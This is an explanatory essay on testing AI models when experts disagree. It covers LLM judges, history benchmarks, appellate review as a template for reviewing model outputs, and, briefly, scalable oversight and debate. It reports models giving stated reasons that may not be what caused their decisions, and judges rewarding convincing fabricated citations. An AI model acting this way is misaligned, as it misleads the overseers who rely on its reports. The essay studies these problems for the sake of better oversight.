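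Lawyers can also disagree with an LLM judge far more than they disagree with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* tested three models on the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates have two hours to draft a judgment. To pass, they need 50 out of 100 points and no fundamental errors. The official examiners and GPT-4o each marked the models' judgments.

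| Model | Total from examiners | Total from GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions, examiners (out of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The examiners failed all three papers, but GPT-4o's marks would have put all three far above 50. The largest gap was over the use of legal provisions. Differences between schools of legal thought can't explain much of that gap, because the papers cited articles that don't exist and applied real ones to the wrong points, which anyone with the statute could check. The examiners admitted that the judgments looked convincing at first glance, and GPT-4o seems to have marked them on that impression even though it had the correct legal analysis.

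The examiners' marks have limits too. The study covers one case and three papers. It gives only the committee's joint marks, so we can't tell how closely the examiners agreed. Their published comments appear to fault Claude for naming one adjudicator instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case required one. Both models were deciding the same case, so at least one of those comments must be wrong or badly worded.

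The four models date from 2024 and 2025. Today's models are much stronger as candidates, and probably as graders too, so the marks are a poor guide to how a current model would do. A tester who wants to use a newer LLM judge could repeat the comparison, preferably with several examiners marking each paper separately and with some papers that contain invented articles.

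## History: incomplete sources and rival interpretations

Historians work from the evidence that happens to survive, and they usually can't collect more. In 1647 the English witch-finder Matthew Hopkins published *The Discovery of Witches*, a pamphlet defending his methods. He wrote that 29 people in his part of Essex had been condemned at once. A historian would ask questions about the pamphlet before relying on that number.

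This practice is called *source criticism*. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) describe its usual steps in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*. The historian places the source in its time and place, asks who wrote it and why, works out how the text was put together and what may be missing, and compares it with other sources. Hopkins knew the events firsthand, but he was answering critics and had good reason to make his results look impressive. If court records survive, they might confirm the number.

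A model that answers questions about the witch-hunt can make three kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What a document says | Hopkins wrote that a court condemned 29 people at once | Read the pamphlet |
| What happened | A court condemned 29 people at once | Compare the pamphlet with court records and other accounts |
| Why it happened | The witch-hunt spread because civil war had disrupted the courts | Weigh the explanation against its rivals |

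Disagreement usually grows from quotations to events to explanations. Anyone can check a quotation in minutes, although readers who agree on the words may still dispute their tone. Events are harder to establish when records are thin. Estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population, for example, range from 50 million to over 150 million. Explanations are harder still, because two historians can accept the same documents and dates and still disagree about how much a war mattered.

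### Recording how good the evidence is

The Seshat Global History Databank, begun in 2011, records both what historians believe about past societies and how directly the evidence supports it. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues describe the databank in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (2024). Researchers code many features of a society as present, inferred present, inferred absent or absent. For example, writing is "present" if a kingdom's clay tablets survive, and "inferred present" if none survive but a neighboring king mentions receiving the kingdom's letters.

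Each entry has a date range, an explanation of the evidence and at least one citation. The explanation can describe rival interpretations, and the wider databank marks some matters as unknown or contested.

For HiST-LLM, Hauser and colleagues turned about 36,000 entries on more than 600 societies into multiple-choice questions. Each entry had one of four possible values, which became the answer options, so a model had no way to answer that historians disagree. Experts had reviewed 14,000 of the entries. Graduate-level research assistants had coded the other 22,000, and the team expected expert review to change fewer than 5% of those.

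The seven models tested in 2024 scored too low for those few coding errors to matter much. Their balanced accuracy, which weights each of the four values equally regardless of how common it is, ranged from 33.6% for Llama-3.1-8B to 46% for GPT-4-Turbo. Random guessing would score 25%. A model that was always right about whether a feature existed, but guessed whether the evidence was direct, would score 50%. The published scores therefore don't show how much of the error was about the past and how much was about the evidence.

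These figures are now out of date. In July 2026, Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page still listed only the original seven models. It reports plain accuracy, and by that measure Llama-3.1-70B (53.2%) scores slightly higher than GPT-4-Turbo (53.0%).

### Leaving out contested questions

Some testers avoid disagreement by removing the questions that cause it. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ProHist-Bench around the examinations that imperial China used to choose officials for over 1,300 years. Six historians each wrote 100 questions with reference answers and grading criteria, and the final benchmark has 400 questions. The team discarded questions that were too easy, too subjective, or so contested that it could not define stable criteria from the chosen sources. It does not report how many it discarded for each reason.

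Leaving out the questions that divide historians is understandable, but it changes what the score measures. Suppose historians agree on 70 out of 100 questions and are divided on the other 30. Model A earns 80% of the marks on the agreed questions but only 20% on the divided ones, where it presents one school's view as fact. Model B earns 75% on the agreed questions and 70% on the divided ones. Model A scores higher on the filtered test, by 80% to 75%, but Model B would score higher on the full test, by 73.5% to 62%. A historian who wanted help with open questions and relied on the filtered score would choose Model A, even though Model B handles those questions better.

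Gao and colleagues' reference answers follow the mainstream view but list several positions on unsettled issues, and 97 of the 10,891 criteria concern "viewpoint integration". Most models met between 2% and 12% of these, and the best met 23%. The researchers call this the models' most prominent weakness, but the models also left out most of the facts the historians wanted. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest, met 12% of the viewpoint criteria and 26% of those on organizing facts. Because fewer than 1% of the criteria concern viewpoints, a model could ignore rival views with little effect on its score.

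The best model scored 28 out of 100 on the three question types other than essays in classical style. Some of the shortfall came from how the models wrote, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 13 to 26 when the prompt asked for professional work. DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers. Its marks had correlated best with historians' marks (0.77) in a trial on 50 answers. But it also took the test and came second, so the results are worth checking with a different grader.

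About 20 history professors and doctoral students also took the test. The best models were competitive with them on historical reasoning, but on terms and facts they were far behind historians who had access to sources. The reasoning result covers only questions for which historians could agree on criteria. Removing disputes also does not prevent factual errors. A published sample question gives the 46th year of the Qianlong emperor's reign as 1749, but it was 1781.

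HistBench, a set of 414 questions, largely excludes contested questions through its format, though it has no stated rule against them. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning*, required a "definitive, validated" answer to each question. The correct options in multiple-choice questions follow current scholarly consensus, and reviewers sent ambiguous questions back for revision. One sample entry asks for the date of a Latin inscription on a Roman milestone and gives the answer as "Circa 220 CE", based on a style typical of the Severan dynasty. The Severans ruled from 193 to 235, so another specialist might defend a date of 205. Seshat's distinction between direct evidence and inference would be useful for such an answer.

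Qiu and colleagues also removed questions that more than two strong models could solve without the source materials. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 helped filter the questions and later scored 18.6% and 14.5% with web search. Those scores are low partly because the filter removed questions that these models could answer.

Other researchers keep questions that have no single answer. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent English-language life from 1831 to 1930, and scores the hardest questions by comparing responses with several valid answers and some convincing wrong ones. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tests whether systems can match names in sources on the Mongol world, and allows them to abstain. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025) suggests letting annotators give several labels or record their confidence.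 A historian would learn more about open questions from any of these approaches than from a test that leaves such questions out.

### Rival accounts that are not equally good

Some disputes don't deserve a balanced answer. In the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, a nuclear waste tank exploded in the Urals and spread radiation over nearby villages. Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) collects 500 such events from 45 countries and regions and pairs a factual account of each with a documented revisionist one.

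Five models wrote about the events in 11 formats, including fact checks, museum labels and social media posts. Three LLM judges then decided by majority vote whether each response was closer to the factual account than to the revisionist one. Depending on the model, 10.6% to 31.6% of responses were not. Models rarely endorsed the revisionist account outright. More often they softened or omitted the worst facts, or treated both accounts as equally valid. When the prompt asked for the revisionist version, the rates rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%.

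The exact rates depend heavily on the judge. For GPT-4.1-mini under neutral prompts, the rate was 8% with one judge and 28% with another. Format also matters, since a post limited to 280 characters has to leave something out.

Five people also rated 30 of the responses, with moderate agreement (AC1 of 0.56). The judges' majority verdict agreed more closely with the human majority (0.72) than the people did with each other, which Ortu and colleagues take as evidence that the judges can stand in for human annotators. As in JHealthBench-L, comparing the two figures is unfair to the human raters, and it can't show that the reference accounts are right. The researchers acknowledge that no professional historian helped write those accounts or evaluate the responses.

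The test penalizes false balance, whereas ProHist-Bench gives credit for presenting several views. Both rules are sensible, but a tester must know whether a dispute is real before choosing which rule to apply. Specialists should make that judgment, and it will sometimes change as new evidence appears.

### When a model and a historian read a passage differently

Even what a document says can be open to interpretation. Johansen and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to identify six emotions and irony in 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books, and labeled the same paragraphs themselves. The model's average accuracy on the emotions was 94%, but its F1 score, which is less inflated when labels are rare, was 0.69 overall and 0.60 for irony.

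The researchers say they had no proof in advance that their labels were better, so they examined two of the disagreements. One was over a paragraph from a letter that the royalist Thomas Forde published in 1660. Forde wrote that the people who had sought Charles I's death now wished him alive, and would gladly engrave on his statue a motto from a statue of the Roman Brutus, *Utinam viveres* ("If only you were living"). GPT-5.5 found anger and sadness in the paragraph, while the researchers found sadness and irony.

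The motto comes from the Roman biographer Suetonius. Romans wrote it on the statue of Lucius Brutus, who had driven out their kings, to protest Julius Caesar's growing power. Forde was using an anti-royal slogan to mourn a king. That makes a good case for irony, though a skeptic might think Forde meant it only as a clever allusion.

The other paragraph came from Hopkins's pamphlet, which answers a series of objections. The paragraph contained the end of one answer and the start of the next objection, that courts were condemning poor people for natural marks on their bodies. GPT-5.5 labeled it sad, while the researchers labeled it angry and fearful. They argue that the sadness belongs to the objection, which Hopkins was about to rebut.

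The researchers are probably right about Hopkins, but they split the text at line breaks and gave the model only a fragment. They accept that missing context explains much of the error, and a historian with the same fragment might have made it too. They were also judging a dispute about their own labels. A fairer test would give the model the whole pamphlet and ask outside historians to choose between the readings without knowing who proposed each one. Two passages are enough to show that such errors happen, but too few to show how often.

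Johansen and colleagues recommend correcting errors in large datasets by labeling a random sample by hand and subtracting the model's average error on that sample. They tried a version of this on Stockholm tax records from 1920, where they knew each person's gender. When a program guessed gender from first names, the estimated gender wage gap was 0.713 log points, compared with a true gap of 0.822. Correcting the estimate with a random tenth of the records raised it to 0.814.

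No such record exists for irony. Suppose a model labels 30% of a large collection as ironic. In a random sample, it labels 28% as ironic and a historian labels 38%. The corrected estimate for the collection is 30 − (28 − 38), or 40%. If a second historian finds irony in only 25% of the sample, the estimate becomes 27%. The method corrects for the difference between the model's labels and one historian's, but it can't show which historian is right.

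### What a tester can still check

No reference answer can settle whether civil war caused the witch-hunt to spread, but a tester can still check the quotations in a model's answer. Each quotation must appear in the source and come from the person credited. Quoting the objection about natural marks as Hopkins's own opinion would be an error even if every word were copied correctly.

The tester can also check where the evidence came from and whether it supports the claim. For 100 HistBench answers, Qiu and colleagues had the question writers verify every cited source and confirm that the reasoning led to the answer, so that a lucky guess would not count. *When Names Cross Scripts* includes a control in which the historical context no longer belongs to the name in question, so a system that still relies on that context is not treating it as evidence.

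Omitted evidence is harder to spot, because a reader has to know what is missing. In *HistoRAG*, Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026) built a research tool for 102,189 articles that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published between 1950 and 1979. An ordinary search using vocabulary from the 1970s returned nothing from the 1950s. A model working from those results could describe opinion across all three decades without any sources from the 1950s. Their tool reserves places for sources from each period and gives reasons for its relevance ratings that a historian can dispute. A tester could also ask specialists, before they see the model's answer, to list the strongest evidence against each explanation.

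Finally, the tester can ask historians on each side whether the model has stated their view fairly. Two historians who disagree about the causes of the witch-hunt may well agree that a summary represents them both. The tester still has to choose which views to include. For example, a model can report the Soviet denials as evidence of what officials said about Kyshtym without treating them as a second account of what happened.

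## Appellate review as a way of settling contested judgments

Courts have to decide who wins a dispute even when competent judges may differ on the answer. They have therefore developed a procedure for checking such decisions, and testers could borrow parts of it to check AI outputs.

### How an appeal works

In 1975, Bessemer City, North Carolina, needed a recreation director. The four men on the hiring committee voted for Duane Kincaid, a 24-year-old with a recent degree in physical education, and the one woman voted for Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher. Anderson sued for sex discrimination and won.

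The trial judge had to give reasons because US federal judges who try cases without a jury must state their factual findings and legal conclusions. The judge found that Anderson was better qualified and that only she had been asked serious questions about how her spouse felt about the job.

The losing side decides whether to appeal, and the city chose to. It had to identify what the judge had got wrong. The appeals court heard no witnesses and worked from the record, meaning the transcript, exhibits and other papers from the trial. Appeals courts in some other countries are less restricted. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that appeals courts in China can re-examine the facts and accept new evidence.

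A US federal appeal normally goes to three judges, who decide by majority. They can affirm the decision, reverse it, or send the case back for more work (a remand). A judge who disagrees can publish a dissent, which has no legal force but preserves the opposing argument. According to Hellman's *“The Law of the Circuit” Revisited*, courts draw the three judges at random from a larger group, and their decision binds later panels unless the Supreme Court or the full appeals court overrules it. Two judges can therefore set a rule that most of their colleagues would reject.

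In Anderson's case the appeals court read the evidence differently and ruled for the city. In 1985 the Supreme Court overturned that ruling because the appeals judges had applied the wrong standard of review.

### Is it right, or is it defensible?

The *standard of review* sets how wrong a decision must be before a reviewer may overturn it. For a trial judge's findings of fact, the standard is clear error, which means appeals judges need a "definite and firm conviction" that the trial judge made a mistake. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, the Supreme Court held that if the evidence permits two views, a trial judge who chooses one of them has not clearly erred. The appeals judges in that case therefore had to accept the trial judge's finding of discrimination even if they would have decided otherwise.

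Appeals judges review questions of law *de novo*, meaning they decide the questions themselves without deferring to the trial judge. They review many of the trial judge's procedural choices, such as whether to admit an expert's testimony, for abuse of discretion, so a choice stands unless it was unreasonable or rested on a legal mistake.

| Standard | Typical question in court | The reviewer overturns the answer if | Similar question about a model's output |
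|---|---|---|---|
| De novo | What does this statute mean? | The reviewer would answer differently | Does this insurance policy cover the treatment? |
| Clear error | Which witness is telling the truth? | The reviewer is firmly convinced that it is wrong | Does this X-ray show an enlarged heart? |
| Abuse of discretion | Should this expert testify? | No reasonable person would have chosen it | How much detail should this patient get? |

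Until 2024, US courts also deferred to government agencies on some questions of law. If a statute was ambiguous, judges accepted the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case in which fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The Court held that a statute has a single best meaning, which judges must find for themselves. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote of an agency's reading that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible". Two judges who both look for the best meaning may still find different ones, so the ruling doesn't prove Dworkin right about hard cases.

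Someone checking a model can likewise ask whether an answer is right or whether it is within the defensible range. For example, a model might read a girl's hand X-ray by the Tanner–Whitehouse method and report a bone age of 12.7 years, while a reviewer who prefers the RUS–CHN method gets 11.8. The model fails if the reviewer asks whether 12.7 is right, but passes if the reviewer asks whether a competent specialist could have reported it.

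If a reviewer asks only whether answers are right, every difference between schools of thought counts as an error. But if the reviewer asks only whether answers are defensible, the model can treat identical patients differently and pass every time. *Anderson* has the same weakness, because if another trial judge had believed the committee, the appeals court might have had to affirm that decision too. For indeterminate questions, a tester should therefore check both that each answer is defensible and that the model is consistent from case to case.

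The reasons for deferring to a trial judge don't automatically apply to a model. The Supreme Court stressed that a trial judge watches the witnesses and hears their tone of voice, which a transcript can't convey. A model that has read the same file as its reviewer has no such advantage. A hospital might still defer to the model to save money, or because the model has done better than the reviewers on cases with known answers, but the hospital should say which reason it is relying on.

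### Letting the losing party choose what to check

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the economist Shavell (1995) explains why courts let the losing party start an appeal instead of choosing cases themselves. Litigants often know whether the court made a mistake. If those harmed by a mistake are more likely to appeal, the higher court can correct many errors while hearing only a fraction of the cases. This may cost less than conducting every trial more carefully.

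To try the same reasoning on a model, suppose it produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer overturns 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. Users appeal 70% of the wrong outputs (140) and 10% of the right ones (80), for a total of 220 appeals.

| What the reviewer checks | Reviews | Errors fixed | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
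| Everything | 1,000 | 160 | 80 | 120 |
| A random 220 | 220 | 35 | 18 | 182 |
| The 220 appeals | 220 | 112 | 8 | 96 |

Reviewing only the appeals costs less than a quarter as much as reviewing everything, and it leaves fewer errors because only 60 of the other 780 outputs are wrong. Checking those 780 would fix 48 errors and introduce 72. With this reviewer, checking fixes more errors than it introduces only if more than one in nine of the outputs checked are wrong.

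Shavell (2010) proposes a similar threshold for courts, based on the costs and benefits of an appeal. If the chance of reversal is too low, the case is not worth hearing. If it is somewhat higher, the court should have discretion to decline the case, and if it is higher still, the litigant should get a full appeal directly.

The result depends on which outputs users appeal. Suppose users can't recognize most of the model's mistakes but object to correct answers they dislike, such as an unwelcome diagnosis. If they appeal 10% of the wrong outputs and 25% of the right ones, the reviewer again hears 220 appeals, but fixes 16 errors and creates 20. The total number of errors rises to 204, which is worse than having no appeals. A tester should measure these appeal rates on questions with known answers before relying on users' complaints.

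### Should a reviewer draw conclusions from the appeal itself?

In Shavell's basic model, litigants appeal only if the court has made an error. Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, objects that a rational appeals judge would notice this and reverse every appealed decision without reading the file. Every loser would then appeal, expecting to win, and an appeal would no longer be evidence of a mistake.

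Shavell had anticipated the problem and suggested that procedural rules should forbid the inference. Schwartz replies that a judge would still have a reason to break such a rule whenever a case came up. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) answers that judges in fact base their decisions on what happened at trial. Teachers of civil procedure whom Shavell consulted agreed that it would be "unseemly" for a judge to cite the fact that someone appealed as a reason for the decision.

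The reply also explains how a fee can discourage weak appeals. Suppose a litigant would gain $10,000 from a reversal, with an 80% chance of success if the court made an error and a 10% chance if it didn't. The appeal is worth $8,000 if there was an error and $1,000 if there wasn't. If appealing costs $500, the litigant will appeal either way. A $2,000 fee raises the cost to $2,500, so the litigant will appeal only if there was an error. If appealing costs $9,000, the litigant won't appeal even after an error, but a $3,000 subsidy would make an appeal worthwhile in that case.

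One fee can't separate strong appeals from weak ones for everyone, because a company with $100,000 at stake would pay $2,500 for a 10% chance of winning. Shavell's original article does consider differences among litigants. For a public chatbot, though, even a small fee would probably discourage poorer users with good objections.

Schwartz's objection is easier to meet with AI outputs than in court, because the tester controls what the reviewer sees. The tester can mix the appealed outputs with others chosen at random and hide which are which. This also shows how often the reviewer overturns answers that nobody challenged. But the reviewer then can't read the user's objection, which may contain the best evidence of a mistake. The tester could have a second model write an objection to every output in the batch, as in AI debate, and add any facts the user supplied.

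Schwartz also objects that Shavell lets litigants choose whether to appeal but treats the cases that reach trial as fixed, which exaggerates the value of appeals compared with better trials. A developer would make the equivalent mistake by spending so much on handling complaints that little was left for improving the model.

### How the threat of appeal changes decisions

Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the possibility of appeal can improve decisions even if nobody appeals. Suppose the correct award in a lawsuit is $100,000, an appeal costs each side $10,000, and the appeals court always corrects the award. A judge who favors the plaintiff would like to award $130,000, but the defendant would appeal anything above $110,000. The judge therefore awards $110,000, and nobody appeals. If the judge favors the defendant, the award is $90,000.

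In general, the judge can depart from the correct award by the cost of an appeal without provoking one. With several levels of appeal, the departure can be as large as the combined cost of all the levels. Real judges can't predict perfectly who will appeal, so some appeals occur, and Shavell shows that they may then cost more than they are worth.

Random inspections can also deter judges from making bad decisions, but someone has to pay for them even if every decision is correct. Shavell describes appeals as "monitoring from below by an informed party". Appeals work this way only when an error harms someone who can appeal. If a claimant is the only party to a benefits decision, they will challenge a payment that is too low but not one that is too high.

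Most chatbots have the same problem. If a model wrongly tells a tenant that the law allows them to stop paying rent, the tenant is unlikely to complain and the landlord isn't in the conversation. In the earlier example, suppose 100 of the 200 errors please the user and draw no appeals, while users still appeal 70% of the other 100. Review then leaves 152 errors instead of 96, including all 100 that please the user. Only random checks or complaints from people outside the conversation would find those 100.

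The threat of reversal can also make decisions worse. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, distinguish between judges who fear for their reputation and judges who care mainly about the final result. The possibility of appeal may make the first group work harder but the second work less, because the appeals court will catch some of their mistakes. A doctor who signs off on a model's advice might likewise check it less carefully if someone else will review it later.

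*Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert 2019) shows that appeals can bias a judge who has no preference between the parties. In this model, the party with more resources is better at finding the judge's mistakes. A judge who cares more about avoiding reversal than about getting the right result will favor that party in close cases, because the weaker party is less likely to expose an error. A judge who cares more about the right result will favor the weaker party and rely on the stronger one to expose any mistake.

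In one of Hübert's illustrations, a judge loses six times as much from a reversal as they gain from a correct result, and the plaintiff has to spend almost twice as much as the defendant to mount an equally strong appeal. The formula implies that the judge will rule for the plaintiff only if the plaintiff's chance of being right is above about 56%, whereas for an impartial judge the threshold would be 50%. Litigants' resources do differ in practice. Hübert reports that about 25% of federal civil cases filed in 2016 had a plaintiff without a lawyer, while about 3% had a defendant without one.

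A developer who counts reversals as failures can give a model the same bias as a judge who tries to avoid reversals to protect their career. If hospitals appeal an insurance model's decisions more effectively than patients do, changing the model to reduce reversals will tend to favor hospitals. The developer could limit this bias by measuring errors on a random sample of decisions, where the strength of the appeal makes no difference.

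### How many reviewers, and what they vote on

*Appellate Panels and Second Opinions*, by Saul Levmore, proposes that a single judge should hear most appeals. If that judge agrees with the lower court, the case ends. If not, a second appellate judge joins, and the case is decided by a majority of the three judges, including the lower-court judge.

If every judge is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, a panel of three is right 89.6% of the time. Levmore's procedure is equally accurate but needs an average of only 1.32 appeals judges, because the second joins in 32% of cases.

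However, this calculation assumes that the first decision should count as a full vote. In the example of the 1,000 outputs, only 80 of the 220 appealed were right. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, Levmore's procedure would give the right answer on about 76% of those appeals. A single reviewer who ignored the model's answer would be right on 80%, and a fresh panel of three would be right on 90%. The procedure suits a model whose appealed answers are usually right.

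A panel's votes may not be independent. McCloud (2025) discusses panel effects, in which a judge's colleagues influence how the judge votes. A tester can reduce this influence by collecting each reviewer's answer before any discussion.

*The Threes* estimates that the vast majority of US Supreme Court cases from recent decades would have come out the same way if panels of three justices had decided them, with a procedure for rehearing some cases before all nine. This suggests that testers could start with a small panel of reviewers and add more when the panel disagrees.

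Panels face another difficulty when a decision depends on several issues. *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986) describes a defendant who appeals a conviction on the grounds that the police forced a confession and that the court chose the jury unfairly. Either ground would be enough to overturn the conviction.

| | Forced confession? | Unfair jury selection? | Overturn the conviction? |
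|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

If the judges vote on each issue, both grounds fail and the conviction stands. If they vote on the outcome, they overturn the conviction two to one. Kornhauser and Sager think it seems unfair to imprison someone when two of three judges consider the trial defective, but they also see a case for voting by issue, which gives later courts clearer rules to follow. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) describes the same conflict in a contract case. A majority finds that a contract existed and a majority finds that the defendant broke it, but only one of the three judges finds both, so the other two would not hold the defendant liable.

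The paradox can affect any rubric. Suppose a medical reply must be both accurate and safe, and three physicians grade it. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is safe but inaccurate, and the third thinks it is accurate but unsafe. A tester who takes the majority on each criterion will pass the reply, although two of the three physicians would reject it. If the tester records only those majority verdicts, nobody will see the conflict later.

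Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, recommend a "metavote", in which the judges first discuss and vote on whether to decide the case by voting on the overall result or on each issue. They would consider factors such as how serious the consequences are and whether the result matters more than the reasons. A tester should choose the method before seeing the grades, so that nobody can pick the one that favors a particular model. The overall verdict is safer for deciding whether a patient should see a reply, while votes on individual criteria are more useful for telling the developer what to fix.

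### What reversal and dissent rates measure

In China, the reversal rate on appeal was about 10% to 11% from 2021 to 2023, according to official Supreme People's Court statistics cited by Yang and colleagues. US federal appeals courts also affirm most of the decisions they review. But the US Supreme Court reverses most of the decisions it hears, largely because it chooses its cases and has little reason to take one just to agree with the lower court.

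None of these rates measures how often the lower courts are wrong. In the 1,000-output example, the reviewer overturns 120 of the 220 appealed outputs, a reversal rate of 55%, while the model's true error rate is 20%. If users appealed 40% of the correct outputs instead of 10%, the reversal rate would fall to 31% without any change in the model.

Many decisions never reach an appeals court. Hübert cites official figures showing that in the year to March 2018, US federal trial courts closed 346,608 cases and the appeals courts below the Supreme Court closed 51,832. Appeals judges who affirm a finding under the clear-error standard hold only that it was permissible, and may still disagree with it. They also make mistakes, and when they wrongly overturn a correct decision, it still counts as a reversal.

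Dissent rates are an imperfect measure of disagreement between reviewers. Justices Thomas and Ginsburg disagreed in 41% of the Supreme Court cases Fischman counted, so at least that share must have divided the Court. Dissents are much rarer on three-judge federal panels, which hear many routine appeals. A judge on a panel may also go along with colleagues to avoid the work of writing a dissent. Chinese judgments generally omit dissents, so readers can't calculate a rate from them. Under Fischman's method, even an accurate dissent rate could set only a lower limit on error, and only for questions with one right answer.

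### Designing appeals for a model

A health insurer might use a model to decide whether to pay for scans of patients with back pain. A patient can appeal a refusal, but nobody has much reason to appeal when the model approves a useless scan, so the insurer would have to check a random sample of approvals. It should also help patients write their appeals, since those who most need the scan may be too ill to argue for it.

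The record should contain everything the model was given, including the insurer's instructions, along with the model's original answer, stated reasons and version. Running the model again is not a substitute, because it may answer differently. If the file doesn't show how long the patient has been in pain, the reviewer should send the case back and ask.

The reviewer should be independent of the first decision, so it cannot be a second copy of the model. A physician is the obvious choice for medical questions, and a lawyer for the wording of the policy.

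Each question also needs its own standard of review. Suppose the policy pays for a scan after "six weeks of physiotherapy". The reviewer should decide afresh whether exercises at home count, because that is a question about the contract and every patient should get the same rule. But the reviewer might defer to the model on the factual question of whether this patient's notes show six weeks of exercise, if the model has a good record of reading notes.

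Once a reviewer rules that home exercises count, the insurer should apply that ruling to later patients. It also needs a way to correct a bad ruling, such as a larger panel that can overrule a smaller one. Kornhauser and Sager warn that judges who each follow a coherent theory can together produce an incoherent body of law, so someone should read the rulings as a set. Rulings based on medical guidelines need a date. After each model update, the insurer can rerun old appeals to check that the model still follows the rulings.

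### Reviewing the system as well as the decision

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes rules for courts that review government decisions made with AI. US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, including 445 they classed as high-impact. Judges can't easily check the technical reasoning behind such decisions. According to Caputo, even when courts look at the substance of an agency's decision, they often ask whether it is plausible rather than correct.

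Under the proposal, an agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" that records each system's purpose, versions, test results and monitoring. If an update effectively amended the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. Courts would practice "deference to audit", deferring to an agency because it had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and not just because it was an expert body.

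An audit can cover thousands of decisions, so it costs much less than having experts review each one. But if an audit finds that a benefits model is 95% accurate and the model decides 100,000 claims, about 5,000 people will still get the wrong result. They need individual appeals, which an agency can also use to find faults that the audit missed.

An audit also needs reference answers, so its result can depend on which experts the auditor asked. After *Loper Bright*, a good audit should carry little weight when a court interprets a statute, because judges must find the best reading themselves. Audits are more useful for factual tasks such as extracting dates from medical records, where the auditor can establish the right answer.

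Caputo treats direct checking of an AI system's reasoning as a more speculative possibility, which would depend on progress in interpretability and scalable oversight.

### Can a model act as the appeals court?

AppellateGen tests whether language models can write appeal judgments. Yang and colleagues matched 7,351 Chinese trial judgments with the appeal decisions that followed, 10.7% of which were reversals. The models received the trial judgment and any new facts from the appeal, and had to write the appeal court's judgment.

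The test set had 500 reversals and 500 affirmances, so a coin flip would be right about half the time. The best system was right 67.24% of the time. It divided the work among four agents, which identified the disputed issues, looked up the law, predicted the result and wrote the judgment. The same underlying model used alone scored 61.42%.

That accuracy would be of little use in an ordinary court, where reversals are rare. If the system were equally accurate on both outcomes, then among 1,000 appeals with 107 reversals it would correctly predict about 72 of the reversals and wrongly predict reversal in about 293 other cases. Only one in five of its predicted reversals would be correct. A system that always predicted "affirm" would be right 89.3% of the time, but it would never find an error. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

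The task also omits the losing party's appeal brief, so the models had to work out for themselves what that party might object to. The new facts came from the appeal judgment, so the court had already decided which of them to accept. The reference answer is the appeal court's decision, so AppellateGen measures how well a model predicts appeal courts, which is not quite the same as how well it would correct trial courts. A model that spotted a real error the appeal court had missed would lose marks.

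### Finality and truth

An appeal ends a dispute, but the last court to decide may still be wrong. Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the Supreme Court in 1953 that "we are infallible only because we are final". He thought a higher court, if one existed, would reverse many of the Supreme Court's reversals of state courts.

Finality is especially valuable in law because people need to know who owns a house or whether a contract binds them. A final ruling on what a statute means also becomes the law that lower courts must apply, so a tester can use it as the reference answer to a question about current law. In medicine, a panel's final decision can settle what the hospital does today, but the hospital should reopen the case if a biopsy contradicts the panel. A historian would likewise reopen a question if new documents turned up.

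Appeals also rely on written reasons, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Judges don't always write all of their own reasons either. In Anderson's case, the trial judge announced the result, asked her lawyers to draft detailed findings and adopted much of what they wrote. The Supreme Court criticized the practice but treated the findings as the judge's, partly because the judge had let the city respond and not simply copied the draft.

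A judge takes responsibility for the published reasons, and lawyers can hold the court to them in the next case. A model's explanation doesn't bind it in this way, and may not show how it reached its decision. If the insurer's model refuses a scan and gives the reason that the patient hasn't tried physiotherapy, a reviewer can check the policy to confirm that the reason is valid, but not that it caused the refusal. To test that, the reviewer can add six weeks of physiotherapy to the file and run the model several times. If the model keeps refusing and now gives a different reason, the missing physiotherapy probably didn't cause the original refusal.

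## Debate when the judges themselves disagree

Appeals work only if the reviewer can follow the case. As AI systems improve, they will give more answers that no available reviewer can check unaided, such as a large change to a hospital's software. *Scalable oversight* means methods that let people supervise AI systems on such tasks.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks one. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The consultant typically has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right on half the questions.

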